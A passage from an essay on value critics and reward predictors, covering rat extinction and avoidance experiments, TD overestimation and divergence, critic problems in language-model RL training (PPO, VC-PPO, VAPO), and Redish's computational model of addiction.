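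The rats corrected the part of their behaviour that lost them food within days. The lever still attracted them, but that isn't clearly an error, because food still followed the lever whenever they left it in place. The nucleus accumbens seems to help with this correction. Rats kept up their old behaviour for longer when researchers blocked one type of receptor there for the chemical messenger acetylcholine, and changed faster when they blocked another type. These effects could reflect changes in the predictor, the policy or the connection between them.

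### When the food stops for good

Extinction is a cleaner test than omission training, because the cue never comes before food again, whatever the animal does. The cue usually becomes less attractive, whereas an uncorrected reward model should keep it attractive. Kamin's rats likewise lost much of their fear of a noise within eight presentations without a shock. Their predictor must have been corrected, either by labels of 0 or by a critic's negative errors.

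The correction also appears in the nucleus accumbens. *Sign Tracking and Goal Tracking Are Characterized by Distinct Patterns of Nucleus Accumbens Activity* reports recordings from seven animals during one session in which a familiar cue came without its reward. Of 78 neurons, 53 fired more at the cue. Many of these responded less as the session went on, and some stopped responding by the end. This rules out a fixed output in those cells, but either a predictor with new labels or a critic would produce this decline.

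Some behaviour outlasts the reward. Sign-trackers, which approach the cue itself, take longer than goal-trackers to stop responding in extinction. A critic with a low learning rate could explain this, but then the cue should eventually lose all its value.

Under PVLV, a predictor trained on labels could keep some value permanently. In the earlier example with the learning rates swapped, the striatum stopped expecting food before the amygdala had finished unlearning, which left the light with a value of 0.41. If sign-trackers resemble this case, their response to the cue should drop at first and then level off above zero, however long extinction continues, whereas a slow critic's response should keep falling. The recordings can't settle this, because they covered a single session and included only three sign-trackers.

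## How critics fail, and whether the brain's predictors fail that way

A critic learns partly from its own estimates, so a mistake about one state can spread to earlier ones. In the A-B-C example, the critic settled on 0.81 for A, 0.9 for B and 1 for C. Suppose its estimate for C jumps to 2, perhaps because C has come to resemble some better state, while the reward for leaving C is still 1. With a learning rate of 0.5, the next four passes go like this:

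| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct value | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| At the start | 0.81 | 0.90 | 2.00 |
| After pass 1 | 0.81 | 1.35 | 1.50 |
| After pass 2 | 1.01 | 1.35 | 1.25 |
| After pass 3 | 1.11 | 1.24 | 1.13 |
| After pass 4 | 1.11 | 1.13 | 1.06 |

By the third pass, the critic's estimate is 0.13 too high for C but 0.30 too high for A. A Monte Carlo learner would have kept the right values for A and B throughout. The critic's errors eventually fade, but only because the learner keeps reaching C and receiving the real reward.

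### Overestimation and divergence

Some critics estimate a value for each action and train on the highest estimate among the actions available next. The highest of several noisy estimates is usually too high. Suppose there are no rewards, so two actions are both worth 0, and each estimate is independently equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. The higher estimate is +1 three times out of four and −1 otherwise, which averages 0.5. If this happens at every later state too and γ is 0.9, bootstrapping compounds the excess until the average estimate settles at 4.5.

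Hado van Hasselt's 2010 remedy was to train two critics, using one to pick the action and the other to estimate its value. If their errors are independent, the second critic's estimate in this example averages 0. In 2018 Fujimoto and colleagues showed that actor-critic systems also overestimate values, because the actor learns to favour actions that the critic overrates. Their remedy was to train on the lower of two critics' estimates. That estimate is too low on average, by 0.5 in this example, but underestimates spread less than overestimates because the actor tends to avoid actions that the critics underrate.

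Estimates can also *diverge*, or grow without limit, when bootstrapping is combined with two other conditions. One is *function approximation*, in which states share adjustable numbers, as in a neural network. The other is *off-policy* data, meaning experience that differs from what the current policy would produce.

Sutton and Barto's textbook illustrates this with two states that share one weight, w. The critic estimates the first state's value as w and the second's as 2w. There are no rewards, so w should be 0. Suppose w starts at 1, γ is 0.9 and the learning rate is 0.1. On a step from the first state to the second, the TD error is 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8, so w rises to 1.08. This also raises the second estimate to 2.16, which makes the next error larger. After 100 such steps, w is about 2,200.

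Ordinary experience would prevent this divergence, because a learner that enters the second state also has to leave it. If leaving ends the episode without a reward, the error is −2w, and the update lowers w by 40 per cent. The estimates diverge only if the data contain at least seven arrivals for every departure. Using Monte Carlo targets or a separate estimate for each state would also prevent divergence.

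An animal could meet all three conditions if it bootstraps, generalises between similar situations, and learns from remembered or imagined events whose mix differs from that of real events. But whether overestimation or divergence harms behaviour depends on how the brain uses the estimates.

### When a wrong critic does no harm

A value estimate can be badly wrong and still leave an actor's average update correct, provided the actor uses it only as a baseline. The average update is a sum over the possible actions:

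average update = sum of π(a) × ∇ln π(a) × (return − baseline)

Here π(a) is the probability of action a, and ∇ln π(a) is the change to the actor that makes a more likely. Multiplying the two gives ∇π(a), the rate at which the action's probability changes. The baseline is the same for every action, so its total contribution is the baseline times the sum of these rates. Probabilities always add up to 1, so the rates sum to 0, and the baseline's total contribution is 0 whatever its value.

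Suppose an actor chooses action 1, which returns 10, on 80 per cent of trials, and action 2, which returns 12, on the rest. A single number controls the actor, and raising it makes action 1 more likely. In the usual set-up, the rule multiplies the return minus the baseline by 0.2 after action 1 and by −0.8 after action 2:

| Baseline | Update after action 1 | Update after action 2 | Average update |
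|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | −9.6 | −0.32 |
| 11 | −0.2 | −0.8 | −0.32 |
| 1,000 | −198 | 790.4 | −0.32 |

On average, learning always favours action 2, which is the better one. A baseline of 1,000 makes learning extremely noisy but doesn't change this.

This protection ends when the critic's estimates replace the returns. The two actions lead to different states, so an error about one state affects only one action. If the critic rates the state after action 1 at 13 instead of 10, the average update becomes 0.16 × 13 − 0.16 × 12 = +0.16, and the actor learns to prefer the worse action. Someone who picks the plan with the highest estimate is also unprotected, because they will always choose the plan rated 13 over the one rated 12. In Byrnes's model, the valence guess determines whether a thought continues, so errors in that guess affect behaviour directly.

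### Critics in language-model training

Engineers who train language models to reason have had so much trouble with critics that many have dropped them. GRPO instead uses the average score of several answers to the same prompt as its baseline. If 4 of 16 answers are right and a right answer scores 1, every token in a right answer gets a credit of 0.75 and every token in a wrong answer gets −0.25, before any rescaling. This baseline involves no learned estimate that could be wrong, but a good step in a failed solution gets the same negative credit as the mistake that made it fail.

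In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) investigated why PPO, which has a critic, failed on long mathematical solutions. Soon after training began, the language model's answers became much shorter and its accuracy fell. An automatic checker based the reward only on the final answer, so short solutions earned no extra reward. The researchers found that tokens early in a solution were getting too much credit, and they traced this to the critic.

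The critic had started as a copy of a reward model, as InstructGPT's critic did. A reward model learns to score finished answers, and it tends to give unfinished ones low scores. Its score therefore rises as an answer nears completion, even if the answer isn't getting better. When the model is used as a critic, each rise produces a positive TD error. Suppose the estimate rises by 0.01 at each of 100 tokens. With λ at 0.95, and leaving aside the error at the end, the first token gets about 0.20 of undeserved credit and the last only 0.01. The language model then learns to favour what it writes early, and Yuan and colleagues think this is why the solutions got shorter. So a good reward model can be a bad critic, even though both output a single number for a piece of text.

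The critic also had trouble learning from the final result. These solutions can be thousands of tokens long, but with λ at 0.95, the reward's weight in the target for a token just 100 places earlier is 0.95¹⁰⁰, about 0.006. The rest of the target comes almost entirely from the critic's own estimates.

Yuan and colleagues made two repairs to PPO and called the result VC-PPO. Before the main training, they trained the critic on the results of answers written by a fixed policy. During the main training, they set λ to 1 for the critic, so that it continued to learn from final results, but kept λ below 1 for the actor. On problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), with a limit of about 8,000 tokens, PPO solved 5.6 per cent, GRPO 35.8 per cent and VC-PPO 41.9 per cent.

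The repaired critic learns from complete outcomes, as a predictor trained on labels does, instead of bootstrapping. The actor still benefits from the critic's intermediate estimates, since accuracy fell from 41.9 to 29.4 per cent when λ was 1 for the actor as well. But errors in the critic's later estimates can still mislead the actor when λ is below 1, because those estimates remain in the returns. Yuan and colleagues' statement that an arbitrary value function adds no bias to the actor's learning is true of the baseline, which drops out of their derivation, but not of these later estimates.

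*VAPO* (Yue, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) adds further changes, including a λ for the actor that depends on the length of the answer:

λ = 1 − 1 / (0.05 × number of tokens)

This gives a λ of 0.98 for a 1,000-token answer and 0.998 for a 10,000-token one, so the final result counts for more in long answers than it would with a fixed λ. On the 2024 AIME, the full method scored 60 per cent, compared with 5 for plain PPO, 47 for GRPO and 50 for DAPO, another method without a critic. The score fell to 11 without pretraining the critic, and to 33 without separate λ values for the actor and critic.

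The lead over DAPO isn't all due to the critic. *VAPO* also trains the language model to imitate its own correct answers, and without this step it scored 54. *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of VAPO* (2025) lists the accuracy of the value estimates and their generalisation to new problems among the open questions. The repairs evidently didn't bring critics back into general use at once. In November 2025, Sutskever told Patel that value functions weren't prominent in current practice.

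### Addiction as an error that never reaches zero

The best-known proposal for a runaway value in the brain concerns addiction. In 2004 the neuroscientist David Redish, in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry*, started from the standard view that dopamine carries the TD error. Unlike a natural reward, cocaine raises dopamine chemically, however well the animal expects it. Redish called this extra dopamine D and changed the error after a drug to the larger of two numbers:

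r + γV(next state) − V(current state) + D

D

The second number sets a minimum for the error. Without it, the drug would act like a slightly larger reward. In Redish's simulations, the drug gives a reward of 1 and D is 0.025. If we ignore discounting and later rewards, the drug's value would settle at 1.025 without the minimum. With the minimum, the error never falls below 0.025. If the learning rate is 0.1, the value passes 1 after about 36 doses, then rises by 0.0025 with each dose and reaches 2 after about 400 more.

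In this model, people first take a drug because it is rewarding and later because D has inflated its value. The simulated learner also became less sensitive to cost. As the cost rose, it cut back on the drug only about half as steeply as on natural rewards. Redish thought it highly unlikely that values in a real brain grow without limit, because the brain compensates for repeated doses. When he made dopamine 1 per cent less effective with each dose, the values stayed finite and the simulated behaviour was similar.

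A predictor trained with the delta rule, which doesn't bootstrap, would also keep raising its output if a drug kept its error above zero. Bootstrapping just spreads the inflated value to the cues and actions that come before the drug. Evidence for Redish's model would therefore show that dopamine acts as an error signal, but not whether the brain has a critic.

If dopamine carries the predictor's target in Byrnes's model, a drug that adds to that target could make the predictor's output either level off or keep rising. Suppose the drug adds 0.025. If an override sets the target to 1 when the drug arrives, the output settles at 1.025. But if the innate circuits are deferring to the predictor while the drug acts, the target is always 0.025 above the predictor's own output, so the output keeps rising until the next override.

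### Does cocaine prevent blocking?

Redish's model predicts, unusually, that blocking should not occur when the outcome is a drug. The error is always at least D, even when one cue already predicts the drug, so animals should also learn about an added cue.

Panlilio and colleagues tested this in 2007 with rats that gave themselves cocaine. The rats first learned that one cue accompanied the drug, and then a second cue appeared alongside the first. The researchers measured learning by how strongly the cues revived drug-seeking. Contrary to the prediction, the first cue blocked learning about the second.

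The result is strong evidence against a large D but not against a small one. With D at 0.025 and a learning rate of 0.1, the added cue gains only 0.0025 per pairing. After 60 pairings its value would be 0.15, compared with about 1.06 for a cue that had no competitor. A rat whose brain worked this way would seem to show almost normal blocking.

Jaffe, Pham and colleagues (2014), in *The Absence of Blocking in Nicotine High-Responders as a Possible Factor*, raised a different objection, that cocaine may be the wrong drug for the test. Cocaine slows the removal of dopamine that neurons have already released, but it inhibits the neurons' firing. Nicotine increases their brief bursts of firing, which the theory treats as the error. The researchers therefore repeated the test with nicotine in 134 rats.

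Each day for ten days, the rats saw a light or heard a tone 15 times. For some rats, this cue came with food pellets or an infusion of nicotine. For others, it came at times unrelated to the food or nicotine. Over the next four days, a second cue accompanied the food or nicotine in every group. The rats could then press one lever that turned on the second cue or another that did nothing. A rat with no interest in the cue should press both levers equally often.

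With food, rats that already had a good predictor made 59 per cent of their presses on the lever for the second cue, and the others made 69 per cent, so there was blocking. With nicotine the figures were 57 and 55 per cent, so there was no sign of blocking. But Jaffe and colleagues had only weak evidence that food and nicotine differed (p = 0.08). Also, neither nicotine group clearly preferred the lever for the second cue, so even the rats with nothing to block their learning may not have learned about it, in which case the experiment can't show that blocking failed.

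The researchers then looked at the seven rats that had responded most to the first nicotine cue. These rats made 91 per cent of their presses for the first cue and 74 per cent for the second. For the eight strongest responders to food, the figures were 92 and 66 per cent. The drop was statistically significant for food but not for nicotine, but with so few rats, this is weak evidence that the two drops differed.

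Redish (2021), in *Addiction from a Computational Perspective*, reads the results more favourably. He writes that most rats showed normal blocking with nicotine and that only the high responders did not, as his model predicts. The published group averages don't show normal blocking with nicotine. He may still be right that the model applies only to a minority, since most animals and people who take drugs don't become addicted. But limiting the model to a minority makes it harder to test, because a negative result in ordinary rats no longer counts against it.

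### Other tests of a runaway value

Marks and colleagues tested the prediction of Redish's model that every dose raises a drug's value. They trained rats to press two levers for equal doses of cocaine, then removed one lever and reduced the dose from the other. According to the model, the remaining lever should still have gained value, because even a small dose produces a positive error. Redish acknowledges that the results did not fit this prediction.

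The model also predicts two dopamine bursts in experienced animals, one at the cue and one at the drug. Experimenters have found both, but the burst at the cue occurs in the core of the nucleus accumbens and the burst at the drug occurs in the shell. This complicates a model with a single error signal. Two bursts are also weak evidence for runaway values, since a drug that releases dopamine chemically should cause the second burst regardless of what the animal has learned.

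If the learned value of drug cues really grew without limit, those cues should eventually cause larger dopamine bursts than cues for natural rewards. But in rats with a history of taking opioids, the same dopamine neurons responded no differently to cues for the opioid remifentanil and cues for natural rewards. Extra dopamine also may not raise value by itself, since artificial dopamine bursts in other experiments taught rats links between cues without making the cues valuable.

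Rats' choices don't point to a single inflated value either. If the number of lever presses needed for each dose keeps rising, from one to two, four, eight and so on, rats will press more times for a dose of cocaine than for a dose of the sweetener saccharin. But when the same rats can choose between a cocaine lever and a saccharin lever, most choose saccharin. Redish suggests that the two tests engage different decision systems, which value the drug differently. A minority of rats do choose cocaine, and these rats will also cross an electrified area to get it.

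Later versions of the model allow for blocking. *A neurocomputational model for cocaine addiction* (2009), for example, assumes that long-term use raises the level of reward the brain treats as normal, and predicts blocking with cocaine. Relapse is harder to explain, because a drug cue in a standard TD model loses its value once the drug stops following it. Redish noted that this simple decay does not describe extinction well even for natural rewards.

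### Avoidance

An animal that avoids a danger may never learn that the danger is gone. Suppose a rat hears a tone and gets a shock ten seconds later unless it jumps over a barrier first. It soon jumps every time, and then the experimenter switches off the shocks. Solomon, Kamin and Wynne tested dogs this way in 1953, and some were still jumping after 200 trials without a shock.

If the brain's predictor is a TD critic, the rat should lose its fear of the tone but keep jumping. Suppose the tone has a value of −1 and the far side of the barrier has a value of 0. When the rat jumps and nothing bad happens, the TD error is 0 − (−1) = +1. With a learning rate of 0.5, the tone's value rises to −0.5, then to −0.25. These positive errors also strengthen the jump, and after they fade, no negative error weakens it. If the critic stores a value for each action, its estimate for staying put remains at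 −1, because the rat never stays.

For a predictor trained on labels, the result depends on whether the absence of a shock counts as a label. If the innate circuits supply a label of 0 when the tone ends without a shock, the predicted danger fades about as it does in the critic. If they supply labels only when something painful happens, the prediction stays at full strength no matter how often the rat escapes.

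In Byrnes's hybrid, the fear at the tone moves towards whatever the predictor outputs on the far side of the barrier. If the rat is calm there, its fear of the tone fades without an override. If the far side also frightens it, so that the output falls only from 1 to 0.8, its fear of the tone settles at 0.8 too. An override could end that fear, as one may have ended David Burns's fear on the ladder, but his took about a quarter of an hour to end. If the rat hears the tone again after a minute, the override might never happen.

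A critic with ordinary discounting would not need an override. With the same settings as in the ladder example, its estimate of danger on the far side would shrink by 18 per cent during a one-minute wait and by 86 per cent over ten such waits. Measuring how fear on the far side changes between trials could therefore help distinguish the critic from the hybrid. The hybrid is more likely if fear drops suddenly after a long wait, and the critic is more likely if it fades steadily from the start.

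In 1963, Kamin, Brimer and Black measured rats' fear of the warning signal by presenting it while the rats pressed a bar for food. Rats that had avoided the shock 27 times in a row were less afraid of the signal than rats that had avoided it 9 times. This result counts against a predictor that gets no labels for safety. It fits a critic with a separate actor well, but it also fits a predictor that receives labels of 0. It fits the hybrid too, if the rats were calm after they jumped.

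Preventing the rat from jumping would give it the experience it has been missing, and a critic would then learn that staying put is safe. The hybrid would eventually receive an override of calm, but a predictor with labels only for pain would still learn nothing.

### Reward from imagination

Herd's theory is that the critic responds even to abstract ideas, but he raised the objection that people could then reward themselves just by thinking. If the idea of freedom triggers dopamine, someone could sit and think about freedom all day. His answer was that the critic can learn to tell a daydream from a plan that will work, just as a rodent can learn that a red light means food except when a blue light comes on with it.

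Herd calls the blue light a "blocker", but psychologists call this effect *conditioned inhibition*, which is different from Kamin's blocking. It gives the blue light a negative weight. Similarly, if the idea of fresh meat has a weight of 0.9, the signs that one is only imagining it could acquire a weight of −0.9, for a total of 0.

One commenter did not see how this could solve the problem in practice, and strongly doubted that a critic open to any idea could work, because it would be too easy to short-circuit. The commenter preferred a critic tied to basic survival needs or to innate social motives, such as a desire to share. The commenter thought even social motives could go wrong if people only rewarded one another with approval, as in a cult. But such groups tend to collapse when what they do seriously conflicts with survival.

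Herd replied that reality eventually corrects the critic. Someone who spends the afternoon daydreaming about meat will be very hungry in the evening. Someone who runs out of money after months of arguing about freedom with strangers online may come to value both the arguments and the idea of freedom less. He also thinks that imagined events must produce weaker signals than real ones, or animals would starve while they daydreamed.

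The arithmetic of TD errors partly supports Herd. Suppose γ is 1 and imagining the meat raises the critic's estimate from 0 to 0.9. The TD error is +0.9 when the daydream begins. When it ends without any meat, the estimate falls back to 0 and the error is −0.9, so the daydream brings no net gain. If a reward model's output served as the reward instead, every daydream would bring a reward of 0.9, with no later loss to offset it. The objection is therefore more serious for a reward model than for a critic.

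But the two errors occur at different moments, so until the critic learns that daydreams bring no actual reward, the positive error may encourage a person to start one and the negative error may discourage them from ending it. This could be worse if, as Byrnes proposes, learning briefly stops when an unrelated thought intrudes. If a phone alarm interrupted the daydream, the brain would then learn nothing from the negative error, and the imagined meat would keep its value.
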